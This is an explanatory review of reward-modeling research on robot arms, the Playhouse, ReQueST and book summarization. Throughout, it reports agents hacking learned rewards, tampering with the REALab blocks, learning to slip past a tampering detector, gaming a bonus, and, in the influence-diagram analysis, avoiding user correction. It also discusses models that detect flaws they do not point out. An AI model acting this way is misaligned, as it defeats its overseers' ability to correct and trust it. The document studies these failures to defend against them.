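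Annotators agreed on which moments in a video were better, but not on how high to draw the reward curve. Cabi and colleagues therefore trained the reward model mainly on the order of the frames. If an annotator's sketch put one frame more than 0.2 above another in the same video, the model had to score it at least 0.1 higher. The model also had to score frames that showed the task finished above 0.9 and those that showed it unfinished below 0.7.

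A robot can't practice faster than real time, so the researchers kept recordings of everything it did, more than 400 hours. These included recordings of people steering the arm, agents working on other tasks, and a script moving the arm at random. For each new task, a reward model scored the old recordings, and an agent learned from them without moving the robot. For the stacking task, people sketched rewards for 1,201 episodes, about 3% of the recordings used to train that agent.

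The table shows how often the final agents succeeded on the real robot.

| Task | Familiar objects | Less familiar objects and positions | Objects not seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Stacking | 60% | 40% | 40% |

Each condition had only ten starting positions, so a difference of ten percentage points may come from a single attempt. The agent for the cloth succeeded in 74% of 50 attempts. Agents needed the recordings from other tasks and almost always failed when trained only on recordings of their own. Even the random movements helped, as success at lifting unseen objects fell from 50% to 20% without them.

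Reward hacking appeared here too. Early agents often exploited what the researchers called delusions, meaning unwanted behavior that the reward model scored highly. A person then sketched rewards for some of the episodes in which this happened, and the researchers retrained the reward model and froze it before training a new agent on it. Two or three rounds were typically enough. Unlike in Atari, no true score could reveal the problem, so somebody had to notice it by watching the robot.

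In another experiment, the annotator corrected the reward model while the robot learned to plug a USB stick into a computer. With 100 demonstrations and about 65 further sketches, the agent reached a success rate of over 80% within eight hours.

Sketches suit tasks in which progress toward a goal is visible. Cabi and colleagues note that sketches would not work well for walking, which repeats the same movements, or for tasks in which speed matters.

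### Diagrams of an agent's incentives

The robot arm could not reach the computer that scored it. Other researchers at DeepMind studied agents that can tamper with their feedback.

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, drew reward modeling as a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and special symbols mark the agent's decisions and rewards. The reward at step i is

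$$R_i = M(S_i \mid D_1, \dots, D_{i-1})$$

where M is the reward model, S_i is the current state and the D's are the feedback so far. The feedback depends on what the user wants, but also on what the agent has done. An action can therefore raise later rewards by two routes: by improving the state, or by changing the feedback. An email agent takes the second route if it gets its user into the habit of approving everything.

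For the recursive version, Everitt and colleagues treated the earlier agents as part of the process that produces the feedback. They found that drawing each one as an agent with its own decisions complicated the diagram without adding much insight, since running these agents could count as "an implementation detail". The simpler diagram leaves out the question, specific to recursion, of whether an assistant could gain by slanting its report.

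A longer analysis, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), used such diagrams to work out when an agent gains from tampering. An agent can gain by influencing something only if a chain of arrows leads from its actions, through that thing, to its reward. Even when such a chain exists, the agent may have no reason to interfere.

In the main example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks at first. The user corrects it if the agent comes past. Two switches on the floor let the agent change whether each kind of object earns or loses a point. The best plan depends on how the agent uses its reward function.

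| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximizes whatever reward it will receive | Sets the switches so that both objects earn points, then collects both |
| Uses its present reward function and expects that a correction would change its later behavior | Avoids the user and the switches, and collects rocks |
| Uses its present reward function and ignores the effect of corrections on its later behavior | Leaves the switches alone, doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds |
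| Treats the user's correction as evidence of what the user wants | Goes to the user first, then collects diamonds |

The 2018 proposal had suggested that an agent would not rewrite its reward if it judged its plans by its present reward model. But the second row shows that such an agent also has a reason to avoid being corrected, because a corrected agent would stop collecting rocks. An agent that ignores future corrections lacks that reason, but it also won't protect its reward function from accidents. An agent that treats corrections as evidence has a reason to seek more of them, which is usually good, though Everitt and colleagues point out that it might interrogate the user by force.

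### A reward made of blocks

These conclusions concern ideal planners, and a neural network trained by trial and error might behave differently. In the 2019 interview, Leike said that a good test of tampering would need complex environments, which were hard to build. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) described one such environment, in which an agent collects apples in a simulated 3D world.

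The agent learns its reward only by reading the distance, along one axis, between two blocks in the room. At each step, a program positions the second block to show the latest reward, but the agent can also push or carry either block. Suppose the first block starts at 0 and the agent earns 1 point, so the program puts the second block at 1. If the agent has already carried the first block to −50, it reads a reward of 51, and all its later readings will also be 50 too high. Moving the second block changes only one reading, because the program then repositions it.

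The blocks stand for a person whose feedback the agent can influence. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that gets its user addicted to games because the user is then easier to satisfy. Moving blocks is a very crude model of this, but it lets researchers measure tampering exactly, as the difference between the value the program wrote and the value the agent read.

Kumar and colleagues call REALab a unit test, a programmer's term for a check on one small part of a system. If an agent design tampers in REALab, developers should be very wary of using it in the real world. Passing the test means less, because people can be influenced in many more ways than blocks can. The agents could also collect apples without noticing the blocks. When the blocks were too far away, agents didn't discover that they could tamper, so the researchers had to adjust the distance.

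### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, used REALab to test a remedy for tampering. In their main task, small apples were worth 1 point each, and a large apple behind a door was worth 10 and ended the episode. An agent trained in the standard way tampered in 78% of episodes and collected almost nothing.

One of the remedy's two parts is approval. The user rates individual actions by how good they are in the long run, and the agent picks the highest-rated action without planning for later ratings. Such an agent won't go out of its way to reach a block, but it may still grab one it happens to pass.

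The other part is decoupling. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks the user about the other, and learns only from the user's answer.

Suppose an agent either works or pushes a block, each half the time. The user rates working 1 and pushing 0, but pushing adds 50 to the next rating the agent reads. If the agent asks about the action it is taking, it reads 1 for working and 50 for pushing, so it learns to push. With decoupling, the agent is pushing the block half the time whichever action it asks about, which adds 25 to both ratings on average. The average rating is 26 for working and 25 for pushing, so the agent learns to work.

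The same reasoning gives a general proof. Write k for the action the agent asks about, δ(s, k) for the user's true rating of it in state s, and c for the amount that tampering adds. The average change in the policy π is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big]$$

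The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the network that makes k more likely. We can separate out c because it depends on the action taken, which the agent drew independently of k. The last factor is always zero because probabilities add up to 1, so no change can make every action more likely. On average, tampering therefore does not affect what the agent learns.

Uesato and colleagues tried this with two common learning algorithms, Q-learning and policy gradients. They counted an episode as tampering if the agent's reading was ever off by more than 10.

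| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval (policy gradients) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradients) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with a reward it can't influence | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row shows that agents disturb the blocks in about 6% of episodes even when they gain nothing from it. Approval alone accounts for most of the improvement over the standard agent, and decoupling for the rest. But approval alone may work less well when the agent must pass close to the blocks to do its task.

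The detector was a neural network that penalized tampering and ended the episode when its confidence was fairly high. In a test on a separately trained agent, it detected every case of tampering. But an agent trained against it learned to move the two blocks alternately by small amounts, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector. The frozen Hero reward model had failed in much the same way.

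The ratings in these experiments came from a network that had already learned the task from the true reward, not from people, and the agents needed about 100 million steps. The proof also assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every rating. This assumption fails if an action raises only its own rating, as when an assistant praises its own advice. Uesato and colleagues think the assumption is too strong for many real situations.

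With approval feedback, users would also lose the advantage of judging results, because they would have to rate individual actions, many of which the agent never takes.

### Agents in the Playhouse

In 2019 Leike mentioned that DeepMind was using reward modeling to train agents to follow instructions in 3D environments. He said the method worked well, even though these tasks were much harder than Atari games. A later DeepMind project tested the approach on a large scale in the Playhouse, a simulated home with randomly arranged rooms, furniture and toys. One player, the setter, gives instructions or asks questions, and the other, the solver, responds.

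It is hard to program a reward for carrying out people's requests. DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) gives the example "Put the ball close to the box". The closest place might be inside the box, but the speaker probably wants the ball next to it.

The agents first learned by imitation. For *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2021) recorded about 310,000 five-minute episodes, nearly three years of play, with people in both roles. An agent trained to copy the solvers succeeded in 75% of its interactions with people who weren't trying to trip it up. The team started with imitation because, as in Montezuma's Revenge, feedback on random play would have taught an agent little.

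*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) then added reward modeling. People played the setter with an imitation agent as the solver. Other people watched the recordings and marked moments when the solver made progress or set it back. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on a shelf, picking up the duck earned a positive mark and knocking over other objects earned a negative one. Annotators made 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, some of which had human solvers. That is about 750 times the largest number of comparisons for a single Atari game, although a mark and a comparison are not quite equivalent.

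The researchers avoided comparing episodes with each other, because two episodes with different rooms, conversations and tasks have too little in common. Instead, they compared moments within one episode. If an annotator made only positive marks between two moments, the later one counted as better, and if all the marks were negative, the earlier one did. The reward model used the Bradley–Terry formula to learn a utility U for every moment from these comparisons. The agent's reward was the change in utility from one step to the next:

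$$r_t = U(x_{t+1}) - U(x_t)$$

Over an episode, these rewards add up to the final utility minus the initial utility. If we ignore discounting, an agent therefore gets no extra reward for repeatedly dropping the duck and picking it up again, as long as the model lowers the utility each time the duck falls.

For reinforcement learning, the program rebuilt the room from a recorded episode and replayed what the human setter had said and done, while the agent acted freely. The replayed setter could not answer the agent's questions, so the agent could not practice real conversations this way.

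The resulting agent succeeded in 89% of live interactions with people. Abramson and colleagues report this as 92% of human performance in some passages and 93% in others, so people succeeded about 96% of the time. On a programmed test of placing one object next to another, the agent succeeded about twice as often as the imitation agent. It also did better than an imitation agent with more than twice as many parameters.

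Another agent, trained on programmed rewards for six simple tests, did well on those tests but poorly on 162 difficult requests that people had made in real interactions. The programmed rewards taught it too narrow a version of the task, which is strong evidence for learning the reward from people in such an environment.

The reward model in the main experiment was frozen, but users still judged that the agent improved. This was probably because the agent also kept training on human demonstrations, which discouraged it from drifting into strange behavior. The researchers also tested repeated feedback on one task, building towers. They trained an agent using feedback on 55,000 episodes, collected 66,000 more episodes with that agent, and trained again. The second agent scored higher than people did.

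Agents improved more at movement than at answering questions. Having annotators mark progress moment by moment could also make agents shortsighted. For example, to put a book at the bottom of a full box, an agent must first take everything out, which may look like a mistake to the annotator.

### No evaluation assistants yet

The robot and Playhouse studies are good evidence that a single step of reward modeling can work outside Atari, with a real machine and with open-ended requests. Both relied on demonstrations as well as judgments, and the robot arm's reward model needed repeated correction. The tampering experiments support a narrower conclusion because their feedback was simulated.

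None of this work used an evaluation assistant. In the decoupled approval experiments, the network that rated actions replaced the user rather than helping one. In the Playhouse, Abramson and colleagues also trained a model to play the setter, so that the solver could practice with it instead of with recordings. This model helped train another agent, but it only gave instructions and did not evaluate the solver's behavior. The annotators didn't need help judging, since they could see, for example, whether a duck was on a shelf. Leike had expected recursion to become worth trying when tasks that people could judge directly ran out, and DeepMind had not yet reached that point.

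## 2019–2022: learning about danger from imagined behavior

In the robot and Playhouse studies, an agent's mistakes did little harm. Researchers at DeepMind also worked on tasks where mistakes matter more, because the 2018 proposal had listed unacceptable outcomes as an obstacle. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) explained in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent must drive a car off a cliff to learn not to do so.

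Online feedback comes too late to prevent this. The 2018 proposal included the idea of asking the user about behavior that has never happened. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues turned this idea into a working method, ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019). A learned simulator produces trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, that nobody carries out. The user judges them, and the agent starts acting only after the reward model has learned from these judgments.

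### How ReQueST works

The first step is to collect recordings from the training environment, without any feedback from the user. Reddy and colleagues did this by having an agent act at random. They used the recordings to train the simulator, which consists of a dynamics model and a model of the states in which an attempt can start. Write s for a state and a for an action. The two models together give the probability of any trajectory τ:

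$$p(\tau) \propto p(s_0) \prod_{t} p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

A trajectory is probable if each state is roughly what the dynamics model expects after the previous state and action.

Next, a program searches for trajectories to show the user. It looks for the one that maximizes

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where J measures how useful the user's judgment would be and λ sets how much realism counts. Suppose a clip of a car drifting toward the roadside has J = 1 and log p = −10, and a clip of a car flying over a house has J = 3 and log p = −50. When λ is 0, the program picks the flying car. When λ is 0.1, the scores are 0 for the roadside and −2 for the flying car, so it picks the roadside.

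Reddy and colleagues used four versions of J, and their program made one query of each type in every round.

| Type of query | What the program looks for | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain | Behavior on which several reward models disagree | Getting answers that are likely to change the predictions |
| Highest reward | Behavior that the reward model rates best | Finding errors that an agent would exploit |
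| Lowest reward | Behavior that the reward model rates worst | Adding examples of danger, which are otherwise rare |
| Most novel | Behavior least like anything the user has judged | Covering many situations early on, when estimates of uncertainty are still poor |

They illustrate the value of unusual queries with the trolley problem, in which a train will hit people unless the driver diverts it onto another track. Suppose that in every recorded case, either one track is empty or the current track has fewer people on it. Someone who wants to minimize deaths and someone who refuses to divert a train toward anybody would always make the same choice. To tell them apart, the program has to generate a hypothetical case with several people on the current track and one on the other.

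The user labels every step of the imagined behavior as good, neutral or unsafe. Four neural networks learn to predict the labels, and the reward model averages their predictions. Each label has a fixed reward R, so the predicted reward for a step is

$$\hat{r} = p(\text{good})\,R_{\text{good}} + p(\text{neutral})\,R_{\text{neutral}} + p(\text{unsafe})\,R_{\text{unsafe}}$$

In one experiment, the rewards for good, neutral and unsafe steps were 1, 0 and −10. A step with a 70% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe has a predicted reward of 0.7 − 1, or −0.3, so the agent would choose a neutral step instead.

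The networks retrain on all the labels so far, the program creates new queries, and the cycle repeats until the user is satisfied. The queries also let the user inspect the reward model before any agent acts on it. If the clips with the highest predicted reward look good and those with the lowest look dangerous, the model has probably learned roughly what the user wants.

An agent starts work only after this, and it needs no further training. It plans with the dynamics model and the reward model, as the 2018 proposal had suggested, but carries out only the first action of the best plan before planning again. Engineers call this model predictive control.

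### A trap in the far corner

The clearest test was a small navigation task. An agent moves around a square with sides of length 1, which contains a circular goal toward the lower left and a circular trap toward the upper right. During training, the agent always starts in the lower left corner. During testing, it starts in the upper right corner, so it has to get around the trap to reach the goal.

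Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two methods that ask the user only about real behavior in the training environment. In one, the agent pursues the highest predicted reward, much as in the Atari experiments. The goal is close to its start, so it has no reason to visit the trap. In the other, the agent moves at random. It moves at most 0.01 per step, so after a full episode of 1,000 steps it is typically no more than about 0.3 from its starting corner. The user therefore almost never sees the trap and cannot warn the agent about it.

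All three methods began with a few labeled demonstrations of going to the goal. The agent's path ran up and to the right, through neutral states and into good ones, so the reward model predicted that the area even further up and to the right was good too. ReQueST's first queries with the highest predicted reward were therefore in the upper right corner. The user labeled them neutral, which corrected the error before any agent could act on it.

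After a few more queries, the lowest-reward queries clustered inside the trap and the highest-reward queries inside the goal. The most uncertain queries lay along the edges of the two circles, where the user's answers showed how far each circle extended. The most novel queries were in the corners of the square, where the user's answers confirmed that neither circle reached that far.

The final reward model detected every unsafe state, and the agent using it never entered the trap. The reward models trained on real behavior detected none, and their agents had a failure rate of 75%. These agents never succeeded at the test, so in the other 25% of cases they presumably reached neither the trap nor the goal.

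The task favored ReQueST by design, and Reddy and colleagues call this part of the setup a "sanity check". They wrote the dynamics model by hand instead of learning it. They also set λ to 0, so a query could show the agent jumping from its starting corner into the trap, a hundred times further than it can move in one step. When they tested the reward models from the original starting corner, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes did worse. Imagined behavior helps when the agent will face situations it doesn't encounter in training.

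### What the 2019 experiments left open

Reddy and colleagues also tested the method on Car Racing, a video game seen from above, where they did learn the dynamics model from recordings. ReQueST again beat both alternatives, whose queries rarely showed the car leaving the road. But realism mattered much more here. Even with a large λ, the search produced incomprehensible clips, so the researchers started each clip from a real image and used the dynamics model to generate the rest.

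The most useful type of query depended on the task. In Car Racing, leaving out the lowest-reward queries hurt performance the most, while in the navigation task, only leaving out the most uncertain ones hurt it. In a third experiment, on recognizing handwritten digits, the most novel queries helped at first but later wasted the user's time by repeatedly showing the same few digits.

A program with access to the true reward answered all the queries, so the experiments do not show whether people can make sense of imagined clips. The method also moves some of the danger to an earlier stage, because an agent that explores at random to collect data for the dynamics model may drive off the cliff. Reddy and colleagues reply that developers can use the same dynamics model for many tasks, so they need not repeat the data collection for each one, and that they could train it on careful demonstrations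 or records of past accidents instead of random exploration.

### Apples near a cliff

Rahtz and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, tested both points in 2022. People provided all the data. The environment was a 3D arena, which the agent saw in first-person images of 96 by 72 pixels. The task was to eat three apples by walking up to them. Two lay in the open, and the third was behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. The arena had no walls, and falling off the edge counted as unsafe.

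Twenty contractors first spent eight hours each exploring the arena. The researchers told them to look at everything from many angles, to eat the apples only some of the time and, above all, not to fall off. The contractors recorded about 15,000 episodes of up to 15 seconds each, which the researchers used to train the dynamics model.

Another ten hours of work went into the reward model. For each imagined clip of 50 frames, a contractor drew a reward sketch, the kind of curve DeepMind had earlier used with its robot arm. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the lowest possible value as soon as the agent came too close to the edge, even if an apple was nearby.

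Feedback came in two rounds. In the first, the contractor sketched rewards for 500 clips of random movement. The researchers trained a reward model on these sketches and used it to generate 200 more clips, half with the highest predicted reward they could find and half with the lowest. They did not use the other two types of query.

The finished ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent moving at random ate one, and it fell off the edge in about half of its episodes. A standard reinforcement learning agent, trained on the true reward, ate all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training, depending on the size of the arena.

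The remaining falls were all by contractors while they were exploring. Rahtz and colleagues had not tried very hard to prevent these falls and think that more careful contractors could bring the number close to zero. They also removed every recording that contained a fall, trained a new dynamics model and collected new sketches. The resulting agent was about as safe as before. It could still learn to keep away from the edge because contractors had marked down every approach to it.

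Accuracy on held-back sketches was a poor guide to which reward models would work well, so the researchers chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the "real" arena and seeing which did best. This weakens the comparison because, as they acknowledge, such testing would not be possible in the real world, where each trial could cause the accidents the method is meant to prevent.

Planning was also slow. Each time the agent planned, it simulated 128 random courses of action, each 100 steps long, and carried out the first half of the best one. A 15-second episode took about 15 minutes, even with the work spread over 50 machines.

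### A bonus that the agent gamed

The sketches rewarded being near an apple, so the best policy would have been to walk up to one and stay there. The reward model scored one image at a time, so it could not detect that the agent had just eaten an apple. The researchers therefore added a handwritten rule that gave the agent a bonus of 100 if the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps.

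The bonus was very large compared with the sketched rewards, which were never higher than 1 and could add up to at most 63 over a 100-step plan with γ at 0.99. The agent sometimes collected the bonus without eating anything, by walking up to an apple, turning sharply away, looking back and starting again. As with the racing boat, the cause was a hand-written reward.

The researchers also tried rewarding the act of eating directly, using labels like those from 2019. They gave the reward model five images at a time so that it could detect an apple disappearing. But only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple, too few to learn from, and the resulting agent ate barely one apple per episode. Sketches worked better because any clip with an apple in view contained some information about the task.

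Many of the agent's other failures came from the simulator. Imagined apples flickered in and out of existence, and long clips sometimes degraded into a jumble of colors. These errors misled the agent and made the clips harder for the contractor to judge.

### Blocks that carry the reward

In a second version of the arena, the danger was tampering. As in DeepMind's earlier REALab tests, the distance between two blocks determined a standard agent's reward, and touching either block counted as unsafe. The standard agent pushed the blocks as far apart as it could, which kept its reward at the maximum whether or not it ate apples, so it barely did the task.

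Only ReQueST produced an agent that could do the task. This agent touched the blocks more often than the other agent had fallen off the edge, especially in the smallest arena, where the blocks were hard to avoid.

This is weaker evidence about tampering than it may seem. The ReQueST agent got its reward from a model that takes images as input, so moving the blocks could not increase the reward. The blocks were just obstacles that a contractor had marked as bad. The experiment shows that people can teach an agent to leave part of its surroundings alone if they know in advance which part matters.

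### Where the method would fail

ReQueST needs people who can explore safely. Almost anyone can walk around a virtual arena, but only a few experts can fly a helicopter. Rahtz and colleagues point out that even recordings of these experts' ordinary flights would not be enough for aerobatics. A helicopter behaves differently during extreme maneuvers, so the dynamics model would need recordings of those maneuvers.

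Danger is also easier to learn to avoid when it comes with a warning. An agent can learn to avoid a cliff by learning to avoid the ground next to it, but a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor gets no such warning, because the cup is safe until the gripper opens. Rahtz and colleagues suggest recording the robot as it drops plastic cups, in the hope that the simulator will generalize to porcelain. Closely following safe examples might also keep the robot from opening its gripper at the wrong moment, but this would not have been enough in the blocks arena, where the blocks could be on the agent's way to the apples.

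The third requirement, that a person can recognize the danger or at least the situations that lead to it, is the most important for recursive reward modeling. People know what falling off an edge looks like, but a future AI system might tamper with its reward in ways that nobody notices. Reddy and colleagues raise a similar problem: a user may be unable to judge an agent's behavior at all when it manages a public transit system or plans a long course of drug treatment. They suggest using ReQueST within recursive reward modeling or iterated amplification. An evaluation assistant could then point out what is wrong with an imagined treatment plan before any patient receives it. Neither study tested this, and the contractors in 2022 judged the clips without help.

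### Learned simulators after 2022

A few researchers have built directly on ReQueST. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) replaced labels with comparisons between imagined clips. It took them from the agent's own practice in the simulator, so the queries improved as the agent did.

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) called ReQueST the closest method to their own and repeated it in Car Racing with a real user. The search for informative queries was very slow. Each 50-step clip took more than three minutes to generate, and the best reward model needed 75 of them, so the user spent about four hours waiting in addition to 102 minutes labeling.

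An alternative to ReQueST was to let a person play the game inside the learned simulator for five minutes, deliberately including some bad driving. The resulting clips were more varied than ReQueST's. When the user labeled them the same way, the agent scored somewhat higher than with ReQueST, though the difference was not clearly significant (p = 0.06). The agent left the road about as often with either method.

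Changing the questions made more difference to safety. For each pair of clips, Kazantzidis and colleagues first asked the user whether each was safe. If only one was, it won the comparison with a label of 1. If both were safe, the user picked the better one, which got a label of only 0.75. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model matches a label of 0.75 when the total rewards of the two clips differ by log 3, about 1.1. No finite difference matches a label of 1, so training keeps pushing the rewards for safe and unsafe clips further apart. The car trained this way slowed down for turns. It left the road much less often than one trained on ordinary comparisons, but it also scored lower.

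The user needed 66 minutes to answer 500 of these questions. The method still worked well when the user made mistakes about which of two safe clips was better. But it failed when more than about 15% of the answers involving unsafe clips were wrong, so it depends as much as ReQueST does on people recognizing danger.

Kazantzidis and colleagues report that their agent entered no unsafe states during training, while a standard agent spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass. Their count excludes the 600 episodes they played in the real game to train the simulator, sometimes driving badly on purpose. They recommend including past failures or controlled accidents in such data, such as a vehicle gently hitting a foam barrier. They have not yet tried the method on a physical robot.

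Robotics researchers now use learned simulators to look for danger, but mostly to test or retrain agents rather than to learn what a user wants. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) turned a video-generating model into a simulator for a two-armed robot. The team edited hazards into pictures of the robot's workspace and had the simulator predict what the robot would do. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to quickly grab a red block, and closed a laptop on a pair of scissors when told to close the laptop. The real robot did the same when the team recreated the scenes with props. People scored the videos, as in ReQueST, but the team used the scores to evaluate the robot, not to train a reward model. The team doesn't cite ReQueST. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains robots entirely inside a video simulator, with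 separate measures for task success and safety.

*StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) is the closest parallel to ReQueST's search. A video model can predict several outcomes for the same action, and a few random samples may all miss the bad one. StressDream therefore searches for an outcome that fits a description such as "the coffee beans spill" but is still plausible under the model. Its objective adds a score for the event to a score for plausibility, much as ReQueST adds J to a weighted measure of realism. But StressDream doesn't need users to label anything, because a vision-language model, which can answer questions about videos, detects whether the event has happened.

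In tests on recorded failures of a robot arm, this search raised the share that showed up in the simulator from 54% to 94%. Seo and colleagues then retrained a robot, giving less weight to demonstrations that could plausibly have gone wrong, and its success rate rose from 39% to 71%. They warn that the search can raise the score the vision-language model gives a video without meaningfully changing the video.

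StressDream also shows how much such methods depend on the recordings used to train the simulator. A driving model that had never trained on collisions could not generate one, even when the search was designed to find one. The agent in the apple arena had coped with a similar gap because a person could mark the approach to the edge as dangerous. StressDream has to find accidents without that help, so it would miss any kind that its simulator cannot produce.

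## 2021–2024: the agenda at OpenAI

Jan Leike left DeepMind for OpenAI in early 2021. Researchers at OpenAI were already using reward modeling to train language models, and some of the work these models could attempt took people a very long time to judge. For example, checking whether a summary of a novel is accurate requires reading the novel, which takes many hours.

### Summarizing whole books

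Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained the language model GPT-3 to summarize books, mostly novels, averaging more than 100,000 words. GPT-3 could take in only about 1,500 words at a time, so a program cut each book into short passages for the model to summarize. The program then joined about ten of these summaries at a time for the model to summarize again, until a single summary covered the whole book. Each summary was supposed to be five to ten times shorter than its source. With a tenfold reduction each time, a 100,000-word novel shrinks to 10,000 words, then 1,000, then 100.

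People first wrote summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of the model's own summaries. A reward model learned from their choices. At every level, people judged a summary only against the text the model had been given. Near the top of the tree, that text was a few pages of shorter summaries, so nobody had to read the book. Wu and colleagues estimate that reading it would have made each judgment more than 50 times as expensive.

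For the final test, the researchers chose 40 popular books published in 2020, which GPT-3 could not have seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and just over 15% got a 5. Some human summaries got the same scores, but human summaries were much better on average. The model's summaries often read like lists of events.

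Whole-book summaries also scored much lower than the individual steps that produced them, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors building up from level to level. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, meaning for a dance. The model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. More training at the higher levels did not solve the problem. A model trained only on the opening part of each book, with two levels of summaries, did about as well as one trained on the full tree.

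Wu and colleagues say the book project can count as a form of recursive reward modeling if the purpose of the lower summaries was to help people evaluate the higher ones. But the model also wrote the higher summaries from the lower ones alone. Under the 2018 proposal, which divides up only the evaluation, the agent would read the entire novel and summarize it, and the chapter summaries would help the user check the result. The book project is therefore better described as decomposing the task itself, with reward modeling at each level, which makes it closer to amplification.

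The difference affects which mistakes people can catch. If a passage summary wrongly reports a marriage proposal, the model will probably repeat the error in the chapter summary. A judge who sees only that passage summary will mark the claim correct. An assistant that checked the chapter summary against the book could find the mistake.

Still, the project showed that people can give useful feedback on work they have no time to check, with help from a model trained on easier tasks. It also gave some support to the assumption that judging work is easier than doing it. People compared two summaries three times as fast as they wrote one. For short passages, training on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons worked better than training on 20,000 written summaries.

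### A critic for summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) did not split the task into parts and helped people only with evaluation. This was the first test of one level of assistance as the 2018 proposal described it. A language model summarized one aspect of a short text, such as the setting of a story, then pointed out flaws in its own summary. It had learned both tasks by imitating people, so the researchers had not yet used reward modeling to train the assistant.

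In the main experiment, people listed as many flaws in a summary as they could find. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight criticisms from the model, which they could use, edit or ignore. Those with help found about 50% more flaws. When the model had written the summary, people found at least one flaw 54% of the time alone and 78% of the time with help.

People who saw the model's criticisms might have accepted false ones just because the model suggested them. To check this, the researchers had people write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden in each. Evaluators found the hidden flaw 27% of the time when working alone and 45% of the time with the model's help. The summary writers judged 73% of the unassisted criticisms valid and 71% of the assisted ones, so the assisted criticisms were nearly as reliable.

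But people still missed more than half of the hidden flaws, and most of the additional flaws they found were minor, typically a missing detail. The task was also not very hard. It took at most about ten minutes, and people were asked to read only as much of the text as they needed. An assistant might help less, or more, on tasks that people struggle with no matter how long they spend.

Saunders and colleagues did not train a model on the assisted judgments. They suggested doing this next, and then training critics that help people evaluate other critics, which would have made the method recursive. They had first tried helping people compare two answers, the kind of judgment a reward model usually learns from, but found that experiment harder to work with.

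### Flaws a model can detect but does not point out

A model could recognize that a summary is bad but fail to explain why, or not try to. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues compared how well a model generates answers, distinguishes good ones from bad ones, and critiques them.

The model writes two answers to the same question. To test discrimination, it picks the answer it rates as less likely to contain a flaw. To test critiquing, it writes a criticism of each answer, a person judges whether each criticism is valid and how serious it is, and the answer with the less serious flaw is picked. The researchers then measure how much better the picked answer is than one chosen at random.

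Suppose one of the two answers is always better, and the model's choice is right with probability p. If we compare the chosen answer with the first one the model wrote, and count it as half a win when they are the same answer, the chosen answer wins at a rate of

$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{p}{2}$$

The table shows what this gives for some invented values of p.

| How the answer is chosen | Chance of choosing the better one | Win rate |
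|---|---|---|
| At random | 50% | 50% |
| By the model's criticisms | 70% | 60% |
| By the model's own rating | 80% | 65% |
| Perfectly | 100% | 75% |

In this example, discrimination improves on plain generation by 15 points and critiquing improves on it by 10. The 5-point gap between discrimination and critiquing corresponds to cases where the model can tell which answer is worse but does not give a person a convincing reason.

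In the experiments, both ways of choosing nearly always improved the answers. For summaries, discrimination beat critiquing by about the same margin at every model size. Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms, but their criticisms still lagged behind their ability to detect flaws. There was a similar gap in a logic puzzle, but critiquing did better than discrimination on addition problems and reading tests. Critiquing can do better because a person checks every criticism, so the model isn't penalized for raising a doubtful one.

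Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might rate a summary poorly because it recognizes the writing style of a careless annotator, without having found any particular flaw. A gap therefore does not prove that the model is withholding information.

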